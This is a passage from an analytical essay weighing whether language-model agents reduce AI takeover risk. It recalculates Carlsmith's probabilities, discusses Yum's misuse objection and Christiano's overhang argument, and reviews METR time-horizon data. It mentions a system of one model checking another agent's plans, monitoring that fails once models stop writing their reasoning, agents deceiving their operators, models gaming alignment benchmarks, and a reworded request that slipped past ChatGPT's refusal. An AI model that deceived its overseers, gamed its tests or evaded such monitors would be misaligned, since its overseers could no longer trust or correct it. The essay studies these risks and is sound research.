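Carlsmith's 40% for proposition 1 is a compromise. He expected it to be very hard to make a system safe in every conceivable situation, especially when developers pick systems by their measurable behaviour and neither control nor understand their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought this might not be so hard. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance. On proposition 2, he hoped that smaller accidents would serve as warnings, but he expected less responsible developers to go ahead anyway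 and others to feel pressure to keep up. On proposition 3, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humans losing control.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Using low and high values for each claim gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10% without revising the separate claims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used the 2021 numbers. If the first two claims keep their old probabilities, the newer figure implies a risk of nearly 20% or more once such AI exists, so they may have started from too low a number. A higher starting number would not change the proportion by which agents cut the risk.

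### Two recalculations

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language-model agents make proposition 1 "very substantially" less likely, because a builder can state the goal, and limits on how to pursue it, in English. They expect a "moderate" reduction in the likelihood of proposition 2, since even imperfect agents should go wrong in fewer situations. They think proposition 3 also becomes very substantially less likely, because people can find a plan to seek power in an agent's files and disable the agent. Software, including AI much weaker than AGI, could do the searching. They suggest having a model like GPT-4 grade every plan for danger, automatically stopping the agent if a plan is graded too dangerous, and then investigating the model that wrote it. They don't think agents have much bearing on proposition 4.

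They then turn these words into numbers in two ways. In the first, a very substantial reduction divides a probability by ten and a moderate one halves it. In the second, a very substantial reduction halves the probability and a moderate one reduces it by a quarter.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Larger cuts | Smaller cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
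| 2. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 3. This disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4. That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The larger cuts divide the risk by 200 and the smaller ones by about five. This nearly fortyfold difference comes entirely from what "very substantially" and "moderately" mean. At the start of the paper, the two philosophers summarise the effect as about tenfold, which matches neither calculation. Cutting the probability of each of the first three propositions by a little more than half would give roughly that figure, but they don't derive it.

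They say they find it difficult to assign precise probabilities and use the calculations to make the argument concrete. That caution is justified. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent" and finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned to game it in training. Nobody has the evidence to tell a 0.05% risk from a 1.9% risk, least of all for systems that did not exist when the paper came out.

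Some people who work closely with today's agents put the danger far higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). His estimate covers only extinction and doesn't assume that AGI arrives, so it should be lower than a comparable estimate in Carlsmith's terms. It is still about 200 times the lower of the two recalculated figures.

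### Cuts that fail together

The larger problem is that all three reductions rely on the same features of the agents. Multiplying them is valid only if the later reductions still hold in cases where the earlier ones have failed.

The probabilities for propositions 2 and 3 assume that proposition 1 is true, meaning that safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones. Since the argument holds that language-model agents are easy to direct and understand, the most likely explanations are that developers built something else, or that they built these agents and the safety features didn't work. In either case, goals written in English won't reduce the number of situations in which the systems seek power, and nobody will find the plan in a file. The probabilities for propositions 2 and 3 should then go most of the way back to 65% and 40%.

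Carlsmith warned about this kind of mistake. He thought people might struggle to fully imagine that the earlier claims in a chain are true, and so treat the claims as less correlated than they are.

It is easier to see the effect by putting the uncertainty in one place. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the powerful systems people build have these features and that the features work, which brings the risk down to 0.05%. In the other 80% of cases the risk stays at 9.9%. (The 20% is only an illustration, and neither paper contains this calculation.)

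0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 9.9% = about 7.9%

The risk falls by a fifth instead of by a factor of 200. Using 1.9% in place of 0.05% gives about 8.3%, so the choice between the two recalculations now hardly matters. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the worlds where the features are missing, and making good agents even safer does not reduce that risk.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their revised probabilities already allow for how likely people are to use such agents. But if proposition 1 stays at 40% whenever the features are missing, lowering it to 4% overall requires at least 90% confidence that powerful systems will have them, even if the features work perfectly. The more modest cut, to 20%, requires at least 50%. Those were bold forecasts in 2023, and they look less plausible now that developers train so much of an agent's ability into the model.

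The split between 20% and 80% is arguably too stark. Trained agents still write a lot of useful reasoning, so the risk in the bad branch may be lower than Carlsmith's original estimate. If monitors reading that text halved the probability of proposition 3, the risk in that branch would be about 4.9%, and the overall risk about 4%. That is a real improvement, but almost all of it would come from monitoring, and it would shrink as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

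The argument also double-counts some of the benefit. When Carlsmith gave proposition 1 only 40%, he was already allowing for the chance that someone would make alignment easier, noting that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If language-model agents are one way of doing that, part of their benefit is already in the 10%, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini subtract it again.

### Why the risk is low at present

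Evidence about current agents can show what is keeping people safe for now, though it can't settle what AGI would be like. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment missed by testing is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour across the board, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower kinds of misalignment. The safeguards include automated monitoring of what the models do inside the company, which is similar to the 2023 idea of having one model check another's plans. The company rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

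In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this part of the assessment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

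This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. The "low" rating also isn't a probability, and the models are well short of the systems in Carlsmith's argument. But the reviewers' reason matters more here than the rating. If goals written in English and readable plans were reducing risk as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected, an outside reviewer should be able to cite them as reasons for a low rating. METR instead cited the models' limits, which is like saying that proposition 3 is unlikely for now because the systems aren't strong enough, while leaving proposition 1 open.

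Limited capability also makes agents safer, and improving them reduces that protection. In early November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, that AI might take over AI research and speed it up. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

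### Easy to direct, easy to misuse

All these figures leave out catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Carlsmith excluded cases where AI gives power to the wrong humans, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside what they call malicious actor catastrophes. Their title is about reducing the risk of existential catastrophe, but their estimate covers only one kind. That kind matters less to someone like Franzen, who worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about AI killing everyone.

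The argument leaves out misuse. *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024, *Philosophy & Technology*) argues that language-model agents make misuse worse. Yum accepts that these agents make it easier to align AI with what people intend, but points out that some people intend harm. Yum argues that more of these people will therefore build harmful systems, and that advancing the agents will probably do more harm than good as a result.

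The first part of this is hard to dispute. Armies, repressive governments and criminals all have reasons to want obedient AI. Yum adds that people may build dangerous systems out of mischief or ignorance, as a well-meaning supporter of a political party might if they didn't realise its leaders were malicious. This risk only requires people to believe that alignment has become easier, even if it hasn't.

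Yum argues that readable plans also reassure people who want to do harm. An organisation that wants to use AI to design a biological weapon might hesitate because an error could kill its own members. If it can read the agent's plans, it has less reason to hesitate.

Yum argues that the harm from powerful aligned AI outweighs the good, and lists seven good outcomes, such as better cancer detection, and seven bad ones, including bioweapons, mass surveillance and cyberattacks. Some of the bad outcomes may be irreversible, while no good outcome guarantees survival forever. Bad outcomes can also spread faster, since criminals don't have to wait for regulators' approval as a hospital does for a diagnostic system. Harm is also easier to cause than benefits are to maintain. Yum compares the situation to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy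 to make. Banning them would have been extremely difficult, and humanity might have destroyed itself long ago.

Yum doubts that restricting agents to responsible users would help much, because hackers steal software, insiders already have access, and untrustworthy people can pretend to be responsible for as long as they need to. Training models to refuse harmful requests has a similar weakness. Yum cites a journalist who couldn't get ChatGPT to write a phishing email but easily got it to write a convincing technical support note urging her editor to install a system update.

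### The reply, and what is left

In a short reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that there may be hard trade-offs between preventing it and preventing loss of control. But he argues that the comparison should measure how much safer or less safe the world becomes if people adopt the strategy, relative to a baseline in which AI research continues at its normal rate without it. Surveillance and cancer detection depend on progress in computer vision and language models that will probably happen in either case, so most of Yum's table belongs on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

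Kirk-Giannini also notices that the table has no entry for a misalignment catastrophe, the outcome the strategy is meant to prevent. Yum would have to show that the expected harm from things like bioweapons rises by more than the expected harm from rogue AI falls. The closest Yum comes is saying that misaligned AI is often fairly harmless, as when translation software mangles a name. But that example is not evidence about the risk that worries people concerned with losing control, which is that capable agents will competently do something nobody wanted.

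Kirk-Giannini's reply succeeds against Yum's stronger conclusion, which Yum calls speculative. A list of good and bad outcomes can't support that conclusion without some estimate of how much agents change each one. But the reply doesn't show that the good outcomes outweigh the bad, because Kirk-Giannini doesn't estimate the increase in misuse either.

If the two recalculations are right, the strategy removes eight to ten percentage points of loss-of-control risk, and the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from deliberate misuse would have to rise by as much to cancel the gain. In the illustration with a 20% chance that the features are present, the strategy removes about two points, so a rise of about two points would be enough.

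If the features are missing, the extra misuse would probably shrink less than the safety benefit. A criminal only needs an agent that usually does what it is told, and can run it again if it cheats or fails in one run out of ten. Preventing a loss of control requires an agent that behaves well even in the rare situations where misbehaving would be disastrous. Trained agents follow English instructions reliably enough for crime but not for preventing a loss of control, so the move to trained agents has weakened Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case more than Yum's.

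Experience with misuse so far is mixed. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards because trials of how much its models help people with biological work gave worrying results. He added that it has seen and blocked potential attempts to use the models for bioweapons. A company that controls access to its model can therefore sometimes stop misuse. But Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed earlier, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts. Neither English goals nor readable plans would have closed that gap. Yum sensibly argues that dangerous users and dangerous systems call for different precautions, a lesson that doesn't depend on the pessimistic conclusion.

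The baseline point also limits whom the objection applies to. Companies make agents obedient because customers pay for obedience, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a safety strategy. Merely preferring language-model agents to another equally capable and obedient kind of AI therefore adds little to the risk of misuse. The objection applies mainly to people who want to make agents better or spread them sooner, because that does increase the risk, and they have to weigh the increase against whatever the agents do to prevent a loss of control.

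## The overhang argument for improving agents sooner

Improving agents also speeds up AI, which leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Christiano thought this drawback was smaller than it looks, for a reason that would hold even if agents were no safer than other kinds of AI. Some improvements will come eventually whatever safety researchers do, and it may be better for them to come early, while AI is weak, than late and in a rush.

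### How easy gains pile up

In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. Christiano worried that an overhang would build up if they invested only millions in agents while agent design mattered a great deal to overall performance. Developers would leave cheap improvements unmade, and a small extra investment could later produce a large jump in what AI can do. He compared neglected agents to "dry tinder" because investment would rise quickly once agents looked profitable, and developers would then make all the cheap improvements at about the same time.

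Making some of these improvements early shrinks the overhang. If someone works out in 2023 how an agent should manage its memory, AI progress speeds up a little that year, but investors can't pay for the same discovery in 2026, so progress is slower then. The clawback is how many days of progress are lost later for each day gained now. Christiano expected the clawback to come partly from general work on agents and partly from turning them into useful products in particular fields.

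He thought the same pattern applied to most AI investment in 2023. If laboratories buy every available chip, they can train bigger models next year. But the next boost has to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

### One day now for half a day later

Suppose an improvement to agents moves AI forward by one day. People lose one day of preparation now. Later progress is slower, which gives back c days, and each of those is worth v of today's days. The net value, measured in today's days, is:

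net = c × v − 1

Christiano guessed that c is 0.5 and that v is about 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. On these numbers, speeding up progress on agents makes no difference.

In this argument, advancing agents recovers only part of the lost time. If someone advances agents by thirty days, people lose thirty days to prepare while AI is weak and gain fifteen days while AI is powerful, so dangerous systems still arrive fifteen days sooner. The gain offsets the loss only because each day with powerful AI is worth twice as much as a day with weak AI.

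Christiano was sympathetic to values of c anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Clawback (c) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +6.2 |

The trade breaks even when v = 1/c. At a clawback of 0.9, later days need to be worth about 1.1 times as much as today's, but at 0.1 they need to be worth ten times as much.

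The loss in the table can't exceed one day as long as c isn't negative, while the gain has no upper limit. Someone unsure about v should therefore expect a better result than their best guess suggests. If c is 0.5 and v is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average result is +1. This may be why Christiano called the sign ambiguous but wrote in the same essay that giving up a day to get back half a day later would "probably be a positive trade".

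### Why later days might be worth more

Christiano had one reason based on research and one based on politics. He expected technical work on AI risk to grow enormously as AI becomes risky. Researchers could study failures in the laboratory and work on systems much more like the ones they worry about. His factor of two comes from this expectation, and he thought the true factor was much higher in many cases.

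Governments also respond mainly to what AI can already do. He judged that one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Two doublings would bring v to 4, and three would bring it to 8.

He considered the objection that altruists do nearly all useful policy research and would do about as much of it however advanced AI was. He didn't find this plausible, because the research had increased in both amount and quality as AI improved.

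Events since then support his argument about research. In 2023 hardly any agents deceived the people running them, so researchers could only speculate about such behaviour. By early 2026 METR had 44 incidents to study.

AI systems will also do much of the later research. This makes a later day more valuable, because more gets done in it, but it also makes a day harder to regain, because these systems speed up progress. Christiano thought these two effects cancel out in a full analysis.

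### Why the clawback can't be positive everywhere

If chips, data, training methods and agents all moved ahead by one day at once, the world would be where it would otherwise have been a day later. Dangerous AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no clawback. The average clawback over all kinds of progress is therefore zero, and a positive clawback in one area implies a negative one in another. Where clawback is negative, gaining a day now brings later systems forward by more than a day.

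Christiano expected the clawback to be positive in areas with little investment, because those areas can expand easily later, and negative in areas with heavy investment. He thought it was probably above zero for all software and other investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for increases in the quantity and quality of chips.

The clawback therefore depends on how neglected an area is and should shrink as funding increases. Christiano's estimate of 0.5 applies to agents in 2023, when few people were working on them.

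### GPT-4 in 2012

To show that moving faster can sometimes reduce risk, Christiano imagined that people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million. They would have needed a larger research community and a larger number of worse computers. He thought that world would have been safer.

Christiano reasoned that going further would have been much harder from there. A bigger model would have been prohibitively expensive, and better methods would have taken a great deal of human work. This would also have made AI easier to regulate. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, so there would have been fewer copies of it and less room to add more. He thought it plausible that if AI had then started to improve itself, the process would have run several times more slowly.

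The world may have been better prepared in 2022 than in 2012, but Christiano didn't think the extra preparation made the delay worthwhile. He didn't extend this conclusion to 2023, when society was investing much more in understanding AI and developers were already on track to scale up by another factor of 100,000. He thought that speeding up AI in general was by then harmful on average, though much less than many people feared, and that agents were an unusually favourable case.

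The story illustrates how speed can use up room for later growth, but it fits agents poorly. A shortage of computers in 2012 would have slowed everything that followed, but agent software can be copied for almost nothing. Early work on agents can slow later progress only by using up the easy ideas, and that effect is much weaker if one idea leads to another.

### Models ahead of scaffolding, and scaffolding ahead of models

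People in this debate use "overhang" for two opposite situations. In a model overhang, which is Christiano's sense, strong models exist but nobody has built good agents around them. In a scaffolding overhang, good agents exist before a stronger model is available. Building better agents reduces the first and increases the second.

Replacing the model inside an agent is quick. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tests a new model by connecting it to an existing scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex, adjusting the scaffold where the model fails for trivial reasons, and starting about a thousand runs. The runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A company can make a similar swap if its product already has its tools and permissions in place.

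Suppose three successive models have strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and good scaffolding triples what each can do. If nobody builds the scaffolding until the third model is out, ability goes from 1 to 2 to 4 and then to 12. If the scaffolding is ready from the start, ability goes from 3 to 6 to 12. Early scaffolding reduces the largest jump from 8 to 6, but that jump now happens on the day a company releases a model, instead of over the months it takes people to build good agents.

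Work on agents therefore moves the jumps elsewhere unless the models also improve more slowly. Christiano partly recognized this, writing that if existing models could already be transformative inside the right agent, the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down progress past GPT-4. Improving agents without slowing the models follows only half of his proposal.

In an online discussion of OpenAI's plans, a critic of the company described a wider version of the scaffolding overhang, arguing that current work and excitement were making the problem worse at every later date. Researchers were learning how to use very large amounts of computing power, and chipmakers had started to design hardware for large models, removing barriers that the critic would have preferred to leave in place. The critic compared the accumulating methods to "digital fissile material" that somebody could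 assemble into something dangerous.

Having the jumps in capability come at model releases has some advantage, because the few companies that make the strongest models can test a new one inside the agents that customers already use before they release it. Nobody can test in advance the scaffolding that thousands of people write after the release. But this is an argument for careful testing before release, and it depends on companies doing it.

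AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has evidence that both overhangs have existed. On SWE-bench, AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. The gap between them, a model overhang, was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffolding raised the success rate by almost 40%. Each new model in a basic scaffold also did worse than the best agent built on the previous generation, so its score understated what people could get from it with good existing scaffolding. More recent tests showed the gap closing, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolding had become less useful or the test had become too easy.

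### From an overhang to a disaster

The critic also thought the step from "overhang" to "bad AI" was flimsy. The usual story depends on another developer scaling up recklessly at the end, and people use this imagined developer to justify scaling up quickly themselves.

A defender of language-model agents replied that the argument doesn't depend on the other developer being reckless. If cautious people step aside, they slow progress only slightly, and someone nearly as competent can still use the untapped ability. When progress is very fast, that developer's caution will do less good. The defender agreed that everyone would be safer if the whole field slowed down, and that regulation could do this because it would bind everybody, but didn't expect it to happen.

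This makes the argument more plausible but doesn't show how fast the rush would be, which is what matters. Any laboratory can also use the argument to excuse speeding up any kind of progress. Christiano's formula at least limits this excuse, because the clawback differs between kinds of progress and is negative for chips.

The argument also assumes that people will survive the jump in capabilities that comes from using up an overhang early. That was a safe assumption in 2023, when Auto-GPT mostly failed and ChaosGPT never came close to destroying anything. Christiano added that he would be even keener to explore agents early if they turned out to carry new dangers, because work done without knowing about those dangers might address the wrong problems.

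That reasoning is fairly convincing for weak models. It becomes less convincing as models get stronger, because finding out whether a model has a dangerous hidden ability requires building the agent that brings it out. A closed test can provide the information without releasing the agent to everyone, so this reply supports measuring agents more than advancing them.

### What happened to task lengths

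The overhang argument makes a testable prediction. If agents were neglected in 2023, progress should have been rapid once money arrived and then slowed as the easy gains ran out.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in one METR estimate. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

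According to some of METR's results, listed in the online newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4, from March 2023, could do four-minute tasks. OpenAI's o1 reached forty minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours in February 2026. By these figures, the length of task that models could do doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

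Companies don't publish what they spend on agents, but the timing of the change fits a rush of investment. Developers greatly increased reinforcement learning in 2025, following o1. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimates how quickly horizons were doubling in different periods. *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial guide by Metavert, gives METR's own fit for the years after 2023, as of October 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the newest figure, based on a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week.

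| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | about 210 days | 3.3 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times | ryan_greenblatt |
| After 2023, as fitted by October 2026 | about 129 days | 7.1 times | Metavert |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times | Faisal |

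Forecasters didn't expect such rapid progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she considered that prediction much too conservative. METR's November update put Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours.

The record supports the first half of Christiano's prediction, that agents were neglected and would improve quickly once developers took them seriously. But much of the untapped improvement came from training, not from the scaffolding he had in mind, so better scaffolding in 2023 might not have reduced the overhang much.

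*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. This prediction applies Christiano's reasoning to training, since a neglected input can grow quickly only until it stops being neglected. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold growth a year.

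This doesn't refute the clawback, because Christiano claimed that later progress would be slower than it would otherwise have been, and nobody can observe how fast 2026 would have gone if people had ignored agents for longer. But a large clawback becomes harder to believe the longer progress continues at this pace now that agents are no longer neglected.

### How far to trust the trend

The most recent measurements are the least certain. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used until November, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged that set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The rest were estimates, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. A March analysis by METR (2026) found that the choice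 of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Cotra reports a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks are, and the true doubling time could be different.

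The speed-up may be even larger than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two to thirty minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was within the easier range, while the later progress, which was faster on the chart, was in the harder range.

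The pace varies by type of work. AISI found that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete doubled roughly every eight months up to mid-2025, which was its upper estimate of the doubling time. METR's results are much less impressive on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year.

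The most serious challenge to the trend comes from OpenAI and Google data on the work their own employees give to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data and found horizons of minutes at an 80% success rate. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart suggests.

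If the work that matters looks more like employees' requests than METR's tasks, the rush has been smaller than it appears, and some of the easy gains may be running out. But four months is a short time, and employees may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. METR also chooses tasks that a newcomer can complete from written instructions, so real work was likely to give shorter horizons anyway.

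### When agents help build the next model

Some people told Christiano that early investment builds momentum, so speeding up now leads to more speeding up later. He acknowledged that the question wasn't straightforward, but thought both theory and the previous ten years of AI strongly supported the opposite view. He also said he hadn't really seen anyone lay out the case for momentum.

AI companies use agents to write code and run experiments when developing their next models. Improving agents today therefore speeds up the research that produces later models and agents. This speedup counteracts the clawback, and if it is large enough, c becomes negative.

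METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that this is happening. METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the index about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

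The clawback requires diminishing returns, so this finding is directly relevant, but it covers only one company over one year. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers are unsure about it too.

A negative clawback would make the result a loss, and the high value of later days, which was the best part of Christiano's case, would make that loss larger. Suppose c is −0.25, so that gaining a day now means losing another quarter of a day later. With v at 2, the net result is −1.5, and with v at 8 it is −3.

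Christiano's numbers were reasonable for the scaffolding of 2023, when Auto-GPT could barely finish a task and wasn't speeding up anyone's research. Anyone applying them to agents in late 2026 would have to explain why the clawback should still be near one half for a well-funded technology that helps build its own successor.

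## Whether helping agents along shortens the time left to prepare

Christiano's calculations about clawback start with a day of progress gained now, but people can't directly add a day of progress to the field. They write code, publish results and start companies, and how much sooner any of these brings powerful AI depends on what everyone else would have done.

### What would have happened anyway

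Suppose a researcher publishes a better way for agents to manage their memory, and somebody else would have published the same idea six weeks later. Agents are better for those six weeks than they would otherwise have been. After that, the only difference is whatever people built on the idea during the head start. If the whole field was stuck without the idea, every later advance could come six weeks sooner. If dozens of other things were also holding agents back, later advances might come only a day sooner, or no sooner at all.

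One commenter on Christiano's essay thought this question should come before all the others, and used ChaosGPT to explain why. If people are about to build something like ChaosGPT, it seems clearly good to test a similar agent first, gradually and in a controlled setting, even if Christiano is wrong about everything else. But it is probably bad to build a better ChaosGPT that nobody would otherwise have tried, or to build one much sooner than others would have.

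The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try. Large companies might also each build something dangerous only because they expect their rivals to. The commenter thought this rarely mattered, since somebody was going to build ChaosGPT whatever the big laboratories did. It matters more for trained agents, which take far more money and computing power than a hobbyist has.

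### If agents are the easiest path

Another commenter asked what language-model agents were supposed to be safer than. If they are clearly the easiest path to powerful AI, developers will take it without encouragement, and safety researchers have little reason to push. If a more dangerous path is about as easy, a push towards agents could change which one developers take. But a push strong enough to do that would usually bring powerful AI closer too, because it shortens one of the paths.

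This commenter knew of no alternative that looked nearly as easy as language-model agents. Some alignment researchers had suggested old-fashioned reinforcement-learning agents, which they considered less safe and substantially harder to build. So the commenter weakly expected the field to rely on language-model agents by default, even without help.

Christiano repeated that, at a fixed level of capability, better agents with smaller models are safer, and added that developers gain less from training them on outcomes. This may well be right, but it doesn't answer the commenter's other question, whether anyone needs to push agents forward.

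The dilemma treats reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents as separate paths, but developers combined them. A third commenter had foreseen how this could happen. Once an agent can compete economically in many fields, developers face enormous pressure to improve it, and nothing requires them to preserve what made it readable. They could add optimisation on top and lose the safety benefits.

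A push for scaffolding in 2023 could have prevented this only by making scaffolding so good that companies didn't bother with training. That seems unlikely given the coding results, where excellent scaffolding improved performance about as much as one new model did. Language-model agents would have arrived without help, and help with scaffolding probably couldn't have kept them in the form the argument depends on.

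### Why the effect may be small

Christiano had several reasons to think that a single contribution barely changes the pace of AI. He used chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, as an example of an idea that didn't depend on any one person. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, several people had independently discovered that it did better this way. People at OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained the model. The idea didn't spread widely at first, apparently because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well.

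Agents had a similar history. Auto-GPT and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting calls to a language model, became popular before they worked in practice. Several groups had explored the same designs. Christiano expected general ideas like these to matter less than the tedious work of fitting agents to particular products.

He also expected each new enthusiast to speed up progress less than the last, because many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could and running short of chips, money and trained scientists. He thought the people most worried about acceleration blamed too many things for it, such as training newcomers, attracting media attention and popularising a product. The effects they claimed would add up to much more than all the variation in the pace of progress.

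The critics also have examples. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that releasing GPT-3 probably helped others build similar models sooner, because it created publicity, revealed technical insights and encouraged open-source tools. ChatGPT's release seems to have increased both the hype around AI and the speed of its development. One of Christiano's readers saw some truth in the claim that talk of AI safety had shortened timelines by drawing people to artificial general intelligence who would otherwise have worked on something else.

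Wasil and colleagues expect that if laboratories shared less, AGI would arrive only slightly later. They worry more about who benefits from openness. Even if nine out of ten groups are careful, the tenth may take a published method and scale it up recklessly. If twenty laboratories are within three months of the leader, all of them feel pressure to cut corners. A laboratory that stays silent can also publish later, but it can't undo publication.

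The two sides disagree less about timelines than they seem to. GPT-3 and ChatGPT were products with obvious commercial potential, but rivals can copy much less from a scaffolding technique or a test score.

No one can know how agents would have developed without Auto-GPT, but later events fit Christiano's view. Most of the improvement in agents came from expensive training at a few companies, which no hobby project or essay could have sped up by much. If work to advance agents for the sake of safety hardly changes when stronger agents arrive, it does little harm but also adds little safety. A leading company can't defend its own work by saying it changes little. When it trains a stronger agent, there may be no one ready to do the same six weeks later, and its rivals may hurry because of it.

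### The case for publishing what agents can do

Publishing a test result is a milder step than building a better agent. Christiano's case for publishing rests on his wild guess that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration, and on his guess that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent. He said the effect was hard to quantify because people's understanding is difficult to measure.

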